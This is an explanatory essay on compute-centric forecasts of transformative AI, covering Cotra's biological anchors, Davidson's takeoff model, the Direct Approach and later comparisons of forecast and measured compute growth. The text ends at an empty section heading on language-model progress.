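# Compute-centric models of AI takeoff and the probability of transformative AI by 2035

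## What the models forecast and how they reason

Compute-centric models forecast when very capable AI will arrive. Their builders estimate how much computation training such a system would take, project when developers will be able to afford it, and derive a range of possible dates. The approach predates modern AI. Hans Moravec in 1988, and Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg around 2000, predicted when human-level machines would arrive by comparing computer speeds with the number of operations per second in a human brain, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

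Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), thought those forecasts had left out most of the computation required. A computer fast enough to run a brain is of little use without the right program, and in present-day AI, developers find that program by training. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, therefore estimated how much computation the training would take. "TAI" is transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

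Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer, asked about the 2030s because the answer would affect what it funded. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained that in 2016 her colleague Holden Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. If that estimate held up, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI risk and could fund existing institutions and techniques. If all the plausible dates had been at least forty years away, it would have made more sense to support slow, broad work such as education.

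### Counting computation

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on a computer. FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures hardware speed in operations per second. A training run is the long computation that adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, until it performs well on the developers' data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten. An AI that needs 10³⁰ FLOP to train requires seven OOMs more than GPT-3 did.

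Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the models use a measure called effective compute. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) defines it as software multiplied by physical compute, where "software" is the efficiency of training algorithms relative to a base year. If a company increases its number of chips tenfold and its researchers find algorithms that do the same job with a third of the computation, its effective compute grows 10 × 3 = 30 times, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

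### The assumption underneath

Treating better algorithms as a multiplier on compute requires a strong assumption, which Davidson states explicitly, that some amount of compute, possibly enormous, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. By AGI he means AI that could perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He imagines giving the experts of 2020 that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it, rather than running an unchanged 2020 program on a bigger machine. Under this assumption, later progress in algorithms only lowers the amount of compute needed.

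No one can directly test an estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, because no one had a large enough computer. If those methods can't produce some necessary ability at any scale, the compute requirement is infinite and the calculation has no answer. The calculation can represent a new kind of algorithm only as an efficiency gain over 2020 methods.

In a guide to Bio Anchors, the research group Epoch AI gave several reasons for focusing on compute. Many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power to run them. Performance improves with scale in a fairly regular way. Compute also has a standard unit, which data and ideas lack. The guide added that compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010 and algorithmic efficiency only 44-fold since 2012. That comparison is weak because the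 44-fold figure comes from image recognition alone. Later modeling also weakens it, since in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, most of the progress toward AGI comes from software. The framework can still account for this because software is one of its two factors, but compute, the factor that is easy to measure, is then no longer the more important one.

Cotra told Filan that transformative AI could come later than her model implies if developers can afford the computation but lack suitable data or training environments. It could also come sooner if a collection of specialised systems did the work before any single model could.

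### The calculation in three steps

The forecaster first estimates how much effective compute it would take to train the target AI. Cotra and Davidson base their estimates on comparisons with biology, mainly the human brain. The AI Futures Project extrapolates its estimate from the performance of AI systems on coding tasks.

Next comes the rate of approach. In Davidson's notation, the effective compute in the largest training run is

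software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent).

A quantity that doubles every year adds about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year to the total.

A calculation with illustrative round numbers shows how the two steps combine. If training compute starts at GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and the requirement is 10³⁰, compute must grow by seven orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, that takes fourteen years, until 2034. Raising the requirement to 10³¹ moves the date to 2036, past the 2035 cutoff. Cotra told Filan that her uncertainty about the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, which would take 44 years to cover at the same rate.

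The third step is feedback. AI that can do part of the work of AI research makes algorithms improve faster. AI that also helps design chips and grows the economy that funds them speeds up the other two factors as well. If the pace in the example doubles for the last three orders of magnitude, they take three years instead of six, and the arrival date moves from 2034 to 2031. In Bio Anchors, Cotra extrapolated trends in algorithms, prices and spending without including AI's effect on them. Davidson built his simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, mainly to add this feedback.

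### Arrival and takeoff

When the calculation includes feedback, the forecaster reports both an arrival date, the year in which AI reaches the milestone, and a takeoff speed. Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but reasons that one big success such as driverless cars might account for 5%, and that AI may already be transforming the economy by the time it could automate 50%.

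Other writers define takeoff differently. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is a later period. The researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

For a fixed AGI training requirement, a slower takeoff means an *earlier* arrival, according to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, because the weaker systems appear sooner and have longer to accelerate research. But the requirement is the most uncertain input, and varying it outweighs this effect. If AGI is easy to train, it arrives early, and the stretch between 20% and 100% is also short, because it cannot be longer than the whole distance left to cover. Early arrivals in the simulations therefore tend to come with fast takeoffs. Someone watching for signs of a three-year takeoff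 that ends in 2035 would not see it begin until 2032.

### Which milestone?

"Transformative AI" covers several different targets, and a probability for one of them is not a probability for the others.

Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* expresses the same idea as growth in world output of about 20–30% a year. Cotra calculates only the year in which a developer could afford to train one model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. She thinks such a model could be somewhat less capable overall than a human. The growth figure has little effect on the calculation, and Epoch AI's guide suggests that she would probably have used the same biological comparisons under a rather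 different definition.

Davidson's milestone is AI that "could readily automate" 100% of cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain. For a plumber, that includes looking at the leak and deciding what to do, but not turning the wrench. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. "Could" means that the AI need not have been deployed. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year if they made it a priority. To "automate" a task, AI must also be able to do it in sufficient quantity. If people write a billion emails a day, an AI that writes excellent emails meets this condition only when there are enough chips for it to write more than a billion a day.

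Even 20% on this scale represents about $10 trillion of labour a year, because world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour. In 2023, Davidson estimated that AI at the time was below 1%.

Several newer models have a narrower target, the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Its next, the Superhuman AI Researcher, must also match the best human researchers in what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also forecasts the automation of AI research in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes,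 has a wider target called PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

The Automated Coder is the easiest of these milestones to reach. Full automation of AI research is harder because coding is only part of it. PASTA also covers the other sciences, and Davidson's 100% threshold adds law, management and the diagnostic part of a plumber's work. Davidson assumes that software and hardware research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so the narrower milestones tend to come first in his simulation.

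Faster economic growth could come at different points in this order. It requires people to use the technology, and regulation or a shortage of physical equipment can delay it for years after the AI exists. But it does not require AI to perform 100% of tasks, so with quick adoption it could start before AI reaches Davidson's endpoint. Cotra's affordability test does not depend on adoption, and it is easier to meet than Davidson's endpoint because her model may be worse than a human at some tasks.

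### What a probability by 2035 is

Each of these models estimates, for every year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then, rather than a single arrival date. These probabilities form a curve called a cumulative distribution. The curve never falls, because an arrival in 2031 also counts as an arrival by 2035 and by 2050.

Bio Anchors combines a probability distribution over the compute needed to train transformative AI with a projection of how much compute developers can afford each year. The probability for 2035 is roughly the share of the distribution that lies within the 2035 budget. Epoch AI reports three points on Cotra's probability curve: about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. These imply a 39% probability that transformative AI arrives in the 2030s or 2040s, and a 22% probability that it arrives after this century or never.

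Later modellers mostly use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for every uncertain input, run the model, record the year the milestone arrives, and repeat this thousands of times. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2035 in 300 of 1,000 runs, the probability by 2035 is 30%.

Forecasters often quote only the median, the year in which the cumulative probability curve crosses 50%, which is a poor guide to the probability of transformative AI by 2035. Two people may both give a median of 2045, but one who is sure of that date to within five years would put the probability by 2035 close to zero, while one who spreads the possibilities from next year to the next century may put it at 25%. A model's curve gives consistent answers whether one looks up the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability, but people are less consistent. According to the AI Futures Project,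 AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave very different forecasts depending on which of the two they were asked for.

A model's builder does not necessarily believe the curve it produces. Davidson adjusts his simulated takeoff speeds by eye for delays and sudden jumps that the simulation leaves out, and both forecasters who present the AI Futures Model weigh its output against their own judgement. Where the model's output and the forecaster's judgement differ, a probability needs a label showing which of them it comes from.

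### The main models

- **2020: Bio Anchors.** Cotra estimates the training requirement from quantities in biology and extrapolates trends to see when developers could afford it.
- **2023: Full Takeoff Model (FTM).** Davidson keeps Cotra's approach to the requirement and adds spending that responds to progress and AI that speeds up its own development. Epoch AI programmed the simulation, which anyone can run at takeoffspeeds.com.
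- **2025: GATE.** Epoch AI's own model also follows Bio Anchors on the requirement and includes the automation of AI research.
- **April 2025: the AI 2027 timelines model.** The AI Futures Project built it for a scenario of that name and has since replaced it.
- **2025: Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion.** It concerns what happens after AI takes over AI research, when software might go on improving without additional chips.
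- **December 2025: AI Futures Model.** It covers the whole path from automated coding to superintelligence, and extrapolates from tests of AI systems in place of comparisons with the brain.
- **February 2026: METR's simpler model.** It has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. METR gives the reason: a more complex model can be more accurate, but it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand.

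## How much training compute transformative AI would need

Cotra estimated the training requirement by asking how much computation went into making the human brain, the one thing known to have human abilities. A person learns over a few decades, but can learn that quickly only because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers may have to redo all, some or none of evolution's work, so the question has several reasonable answers. Cotra worked out six, which she treats as rival hypotheses. Each gives a number of FLOP that would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

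Three of the six anchors in Ajeya Cotra's forecast assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and differ only in how long it must act before it gets feedback. She gives these three most of the weight.

### How big the model would be

Brains don't perform floating-point operations, so comparing them with computers requires an estimate of how many operations would match what a brain does. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, made one in a separate report. As Cotra explained it to Filan, each firing of a synapse counts as one to ten operations, and synapses fire about once a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that comes to roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Neurons may do complicated work of their own, but synapses outnumber them about a thousand to one, so a neuron would have to do a thousand times the work of a synapse to change the total much. Anyone who suspects that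 the brain does far more computation than this will reject the forecast at this step. Cotra calls the brain estimate the most important number to get right, because all the hypotheses depend on it.

She then assumed a model ten times as large as the brain, running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is the time the model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. The factor of ten is a compromise between two considerations. A transformative model could do without some human abilities, which might save an order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's. For example, cameras are bulkier than eyes and have fewer megapixels.

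Cotra estimates the number of parameters from typical network designs, in which each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. She thinks processing 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would match human speech and reaction times. Together, these ranges allow 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

### Horizon length

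A network with more parameters needs more data to set them. Cotra writes the cost of training as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters and K × P^α is the number of data points. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. In a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which means that doubling the parameters calls for about 1.7 times the data. A model ten times larger costs about 63 times as much to train, because it does ten times the computation per second on 6.3 times the data.

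The hard part is deciding what counts as a data point. Horizon length is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. In the examples Cotra gave Filan, a language model gets feedback after predicting one word, and a StarCraft program gets it after playing a ten-minute game. A student may work on a mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer. For evolution, a data point is an animal's whole life, and the feedback is whether the animal reproduced.

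Because H multiplies everything else, its effect is easy to compute. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters the formula calls for about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. Cotra splits the possible horizons into three bands, each covering a factor of a thousand:

| Horizon | Range | Middle value | FLOP per data point | FLOP for the whole run | Median in Bio Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |
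| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ |

The whole-run column multiplies a single central value for each input, while Cotra's medians come from distributions over all the inputs and are somewhat lower. Either way, each band requires at least 1,000 times as much compute as the one before it. At a horizon of a year, a single data point takes more compute than the entire training of GPT-3, and training requires hundreds of trillions of data points. Even the short-horizon median would have cost about $100 trillion, or about a year of world output, at the price Cotra assumes for 2020 (10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar).

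Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learn. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, played for 400,000 subjective years, while a professional human player trains for a few years. A transformative model would have to learn new jobs or sciences about as fast as a person does. Cotra doubts that researchers can write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, so they would have to train a model to learn efficiently, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution appears to have selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years, so it may take a comparable time to tell which of two similar models learns better.

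To check whether this fitted the state of AI in 2020, she estimated the cost of training a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 × 10⁹ parameters, a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, and a horizon of one hour. Training would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, which would explain why nobody had built such a model.

Developers can also shorten the horizon in several ways. They can reward a model immediately for steps that they expect to pay off later. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay without training on whole essays. Some long-horizon skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played it well after training with a horizon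 of about two minutes.

Most tasks mix skills that play out over different lengths of time, and the average horizon is extremely sensitive to the mix. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the data goes to skills that play out in a second, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next longer timescale, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra leaned towards long horizons when she began and ended up unsure. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers found the treatment of horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought it overstated the compute required.

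Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2026 that later evidence had narrowed the range. He rules out horizons of seconds because METR's tests show AI systems completing tasks that take people hours. He also thinks horizons of years are unlikely, since people can break most projects into shorter pieces and employees often leave before a project ends. The argument against years is reasonable, but the argument against seconds confuses the length of task an AI can finish, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is how long the AI must act in training before it gets feedback. Systems that learned largely by predicting the next word can now finish tasks lasting hours, which is some evidence that short-horizon training carries over to long tasks. Developers now also train their models on longer tasks, which weakens this evidence, but it still points towards the lower-compute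 end of Cotra's range.

### A lifetime, a genome and the whole of evolution

The lifetime hypothesis requires the least training compute. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand for three reasons: AI systems were already using far more data than a person sees (GPT-3's text came to about 100 lifetimes), babies are born with useful expectations about faces and objects, and artefacts often cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make than their natural counterparts. Her median is 10²⁷ FLOP, which rises to 10²⁸ once she discounts amounts that companies could already afford. She still finds the hypothesis hard to believe, because it would mean that several rich companies could have trained a transformative model by 2020 but failed to notice.

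For the genome hypothesis, Cotra kept a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but gave it only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched through short genomes that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains, and engineers might do the same. A model with fewer parameters needs less data, but evolution gets feedback only once a generation, so Cotra used horizons of 1 to 32 years and got a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP. She doubts the hypothesis for two reasons. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, and no one builds networks like that. Also, if the approach worked, the model that learns video games would have cost two or three million dollars rather than $200 million, so someone should have made it already.

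To estimate evolution's total computation, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation all animals perform per second. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, with 10²¹ of them alive at any moment. This gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. Nematodes are a more reasonable choice than they may seem, because seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would perform only about as much computation per second, and there were no people for nearly all of that time. Cotra didn't adjust for the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which would raise the estimate, or for the fairly simple ways she thinks engineers could improve on evolution, such as smaller populations and clearer signals of success, which would lower it.

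### Six hypotheses become one distribution

Cotra then gave each hypothesis a weight, and kept some weight for the possibility that all six are too low. The medians below are hers, and the weights are those in the guide by Epoch AI:

| Hypothesis | Biological quantity | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 10³¹ | 15% |
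| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain FLOP/s, feedback as slow as evolution's | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain FLOP/s, bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | higher still | 10% |

Before combining the distributions, Cotra cut off their low end. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would surely have found out. Cotra therefore set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero, left it unchanged above 10²⁷, and applied a gradually weakening discount in between. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and she counted the loss against those hypotheses when she chose their weights.

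The combination is a weighted average. For any amount of compute c,

P(requirement ≤ c) = w₁P₁(c) + w₂P₂(c) + … + w₆P₆(c)

where w is a hypothesis's weight and P(c) the probability, if that hypothesis is right, that c is enough. A crude version shows how it works. Suppose that each hypothesis put all its probability on its median. The total would reach 5% at 10²⁸ FLOP, 20% at 10³¹, 30% at 3 × 10³³ and 60% at 3 × 10³⁴, where it crosses one half. It would stop at 90%, because "none of these" has no figure attached. The real distributions are several orders of magnitude wide, which smooths these steps into a curve.

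Averaging the estimates is a choice that affects the probability of early dates. The economist David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. The discussion of his review brings up the Bayesian rule for combining two normal distributions that estimate the same quantity, which produces a single narrower distribution between them instead of a wide mixture that keeps both. For example, if one estimate is centred on 10³¹ and another on 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, an equal mixture puts about 25% of its probability below 10³¹, while the Bayesian combination puts about 5% there.

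The Bayesian rule suits independent measurements of one thing, such as two thermometers in the same room. Cotra's hypotheses are rival accounts of what training requires, and they all use the same estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, so the mixture seems the better choice. But its high probabilities for early dates depend on how much weight the hypotheses that require less compute deserve, and Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise.

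### Davidson's two versions

Davidson needed to estimate the training compute required for AGI, a harder target than Cotra's transformative model. The summary of his work describes his distribution as the same one Bio Anchors uses, but his full *Takeoff speeds report* sets the requirement for AGI one order of magnitude above that for transformative AI and cuts the chance of needing more than evolution's compute from 10% to 4%. The resulting median is near 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

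The changes have opposite and unequal effects on the probability of early arrival. If the six freed percentage points go to the other hypotheses in proportion to their weights, every probability on the curve rises by about a fifteenth, so 15% becomes 16%. The extra order of magnitude delays arrival by two years at the illustrative growth rate used earlier.

Davidson also gives an alternative distribution with a median near 10³¹, the same as Cotra's median for short horizons. Davidson's two medians are five orders of magnitude apart, or ten years at half an order of magnitude per year. The difference comes from judgements about how AI learns that no one could settle by measurement in 2023. Forecasters can also infer the requirement from the share of work that AI already automates.

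### Estimates from language models

Another way to estimate the requirement uses language models rather than comparisons with the brain. Matthew Barnett calls this the "Direct Approach" in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). He assumes that if no one can distinguish an AI's work from a human expert's, the AI must be at least as competent as the expert. For example, an AI that writes mathematics papers indistinguishable from mathematicians' papers can do mathematics.

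A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly those probabilities fit real text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory. It is the average evidence an ideal judge gets from one token of real text when trying to tell real text from the model's.

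Suppose, for illustration, that each token supplies 0.01 units of evidence and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1. The judge then needs ln 100, or about 4.6, units of evidence, which takes about 460 tokens. If more training halves the remaining loss, the judge needs about 920. People need more tokens than an ideal judge, and Barnett represents the difference with a "slowdown" factor. With a slowdown of 10, a person would need 4,600 tokens instead of 460.

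The last step uses a scaling law, the measured relation between a model's training compute and its loss. Barnett takes the one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and estimates the compute at which a human judge would need more text than a whole scientific paper contains to tell the model's writing from a human's. After adjusting for the fact that Hoffmann's team trained on ordinary internet text, which is simpler than scientific work, he concludes that less than about 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with 2022 algorithms. He calls this a soft upper bound, since developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating people this closely.

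The bound is uncertain, partly because the calculation extends the scaling law more than ten orders of magnitude beyond Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The forecaster also has to choose the slowdown and the length of text over which the AI must pass for human, and choosing the length raises much of the same disagreement as choosing a horizon. Still, the method relies on measurements of AI systems, whereas Cotra had to rely on biological evidence about synapses and worms, and the bound falls close to her medium-horizon median.

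Barnett's personal estimate is lower, about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If the compute needed halves every nine months, a rate Barnett cites from image recognition, his estimate is equivalent to about 1.6 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which falls between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon figures.

From this he estimates a 47% probability of transformative AI before 2043 and 34% before 2035. His milestone is stricter than being able to afford the training run. In most scenarios it means that world output or energy use rises 30% above its previous peak within a year, though he also counts a catastrophe that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. The percentages are his own beliefs rather than a model's output, and they allow for regulation, other delays and slow progress in robotics. He thought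 that without large delays, transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years of May 2023. He changed the distribution after critics persuaded him that it gave too little probability to the years before 2030.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argues that evolution and engineers solve problems in different ways, so the computation one used is no basis for estimating how much the other will need. He also expects AGI to come from methods that do not exist yet, which would make the compute required with 2020 methods irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with aircraft. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900, and by 1920 people could, but it would be strange to describe that change as the methods of 1900 becoming more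 efficient.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) applies the same idea to AI with a test case. If algorithms become only a few times more efficient each decade, then the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program from a decade later, with 8 to 16 times its compute. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks. The example is a serious problem for anyone who takes "2020 algorithms" literally. Cotra and Davidson have a partial answer, since they allow the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment.

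Karnofsky answers the related worry that AI needs some breakthrough first. He points out that the forecast would be too early only if researchers couldn't find the missing idea in the coming decades, even as money and talent pour into the field. If they find a method that needs less compute, transformative AI arrives sooner than the model predicts. On this reading, the brute-force compute estimate is a rough upper bound, and Yudkowsky himself thought that AGI would come earlier than Bio Anchors implied. The argument supports the probability by 2035 less than the probability by 2100, since a missing idea that takes fifteen years to find would be enough to make the 2035 probability too high.

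By 2026 Alexander could point out that no new paradigm had displaced deep learning and that the scaling laws had mostly held. He saw one real change since the forecast, the move around 2024 to models that do more computation while answering. He did not think this was the sort of break Yudkowsky had in mind. He also argued that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. A forecaster who keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gets almost the same answer. Alexander acknowledged that this might have been luck.

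Cancellation is a good defence of the median, but it doesn't show that quantities taken from the brain constrain how much compute AI needs, because the anchor left in the middle also comes from the brain. The defence also fails at the low end of the distribution, which determines the chance of early arrival. In the crude version of the mixture, with each hypothesis at its median, 10³¹ FLOP has a 20% chance of being enough. That chance falls to zero with only the medium-horizon anchor and rises to one in three with equal weights on all six hypotheses. Cotra found much the same when she tried equal weights in the full model. She told Filan that the probability of transformative AI within 30 years barely moved, but when he asked about earlier dates, she agreed that the probabilities within five and ten years were quite different.

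## How fast effective compute grows

A training requirement turns into a date only when the forecaster adds a growth rate. Davidson's formula, software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent, treats compute as something a developer rents. Developers also buy chips and then choose how long to train on them, which brings in one more factor:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of training

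A company that trains for six months instead of three gets twice the computation from the same chips. At rental prices, the extra months already count as extra spending, so a forecaster who uses those prices would double-count them by adding training length as a separate factor.

A factor that grows r-fold each year adds log₁₀ r orders of magnitude to the yearly total, which is 0.48 for a tripling and 0.56 for 3.6-fold growth. Errors in growth rates add up in the same way. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a forecast based on 1.3-fold improvement is too low by 0.36 orders of magnitude after one year and by 3.6, or about 4,000-fold, after ten.

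### The rates Cotra and Davidson chose

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise steeply until 2025. After that, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she expected it to double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a fall of six orders of magnitude, and algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years. Multiplied together, these rates give growth in effective compute of about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 on.

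Davidson split spending into what the world spends on computation and the share of that computation that goes into the largest training run. He guessed that world spending would double about every three years, judging from semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of wartime munitions production. The share can rise much faster, because it was tiny in 2023. He thought it had room to grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but only one or two of those by 2030.

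The share starts growing rapidly at what Davidson calls wake-up, the point at which investors grasp how much advanced AI could earn. By default, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. He says the share then triples each year, but the growth rate he gives, 72% in continuous terms, means it doubles. For hardware, he found that each past doubling of cumulative research spending had produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending rises slowly even when annual budgets jump, so after wake-up FLOP per dollar at first doubles only every three years or so. Leaving out any help from AI itself, he estimated that effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (5-fold) while the share is rising, and 0.4 (2.5-fold) once it stops.

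The table sets these assumptions, as yearly multiples, beside the trends that Epoch AI had measured by early 2025.

| Factor | Cotra | Davidson, after wake-up | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | steep rise to 2025, then 1.4× | 2.6× while the share rises, then 1.25× | about 2.6× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.25×, speeding up later | at least 1.35× |
| Length of run | left out | left out | part of the total |
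| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.25–1.4× | 1.4× | about 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× after 2025 | 5×, then 2.5× | 11–12× or more |

### Two ways to total the miss

Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's 2025 reassessment of Davidson's model, reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold overall, compared with the 3.6-fold growth assumed. The gap widens to about 12-fold measured and 2.5-fold assumed if one uses the default settings of Davidson's simulation and measures physical compute from the training runs.

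The assumed totals differ mostly because of spending. A total of 3.6 requires spending to roughly double every year, as it does during the early scale-up that both forecasters expected. Under the default settings, the share of chips used for training grows more slowly, by about 55% a year, which lowers the total to 2.5.

Both measured totals use 3-fold progress in algorithms, so they differ only in physical compute. Astral Codex Ten multiplies spending, price and length of run to get 3.6-fold growth. Epoch AI counted the FLOP in the largest runs directly and found growth of four to five times a year. Multiplying the low end of that range by three gives a total of 12. Spending growth of 2.6-fold and price improvement of 1.35-fold multiply to only about 3.5, which is below Epoch AI's range. Longer runs could explain the gap, and so could an error in one of the estimates. The *International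 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5-fold growth for the most compute-intensive models, which would raise the total to 15.

In the Astral Codex Ten version, physical compute alone grew as fast as the two forecasters expected *effective* compute to grow. But algorithms still account for about three quarters of the forecast error, measured in orders of magnitude.

### One study of image recognition

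Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the score that AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012, had reached on the ImageNet test. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The computation needed therefore halved about every 16 months, which is 1.7-fold progress a year.

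Cotra then slowed the rate to one doubling every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Progress towards one would have to come indirectly, and might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said that the size of this adjustment was a judgement call and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction. In 2023, Davidson kept her 2.5-year doubling time but called it conservative, because most measurements he knew of showed doublings every one to two years.

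Cotra's choice of study contributed more to the shortfall than her adjustment did. If she had used the 16-month halving time unadjusted, about 70% of the shortfall against a 3-fold annual rate would have remained. According to Astral Codex Ten, this remaining shortfall arose because by 2019 researchers had already found the easy ways to reach AlexNet's score, whereas work on the most advanced AI still had plenty of room for improvement. That may be right, but the study's estimate was also low for computer vision. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* cites later work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that put progress in that field at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold. Hernandez and Brown's rate, about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, falls just below the 80% interval around that estimate.

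### Measuring progress in language models

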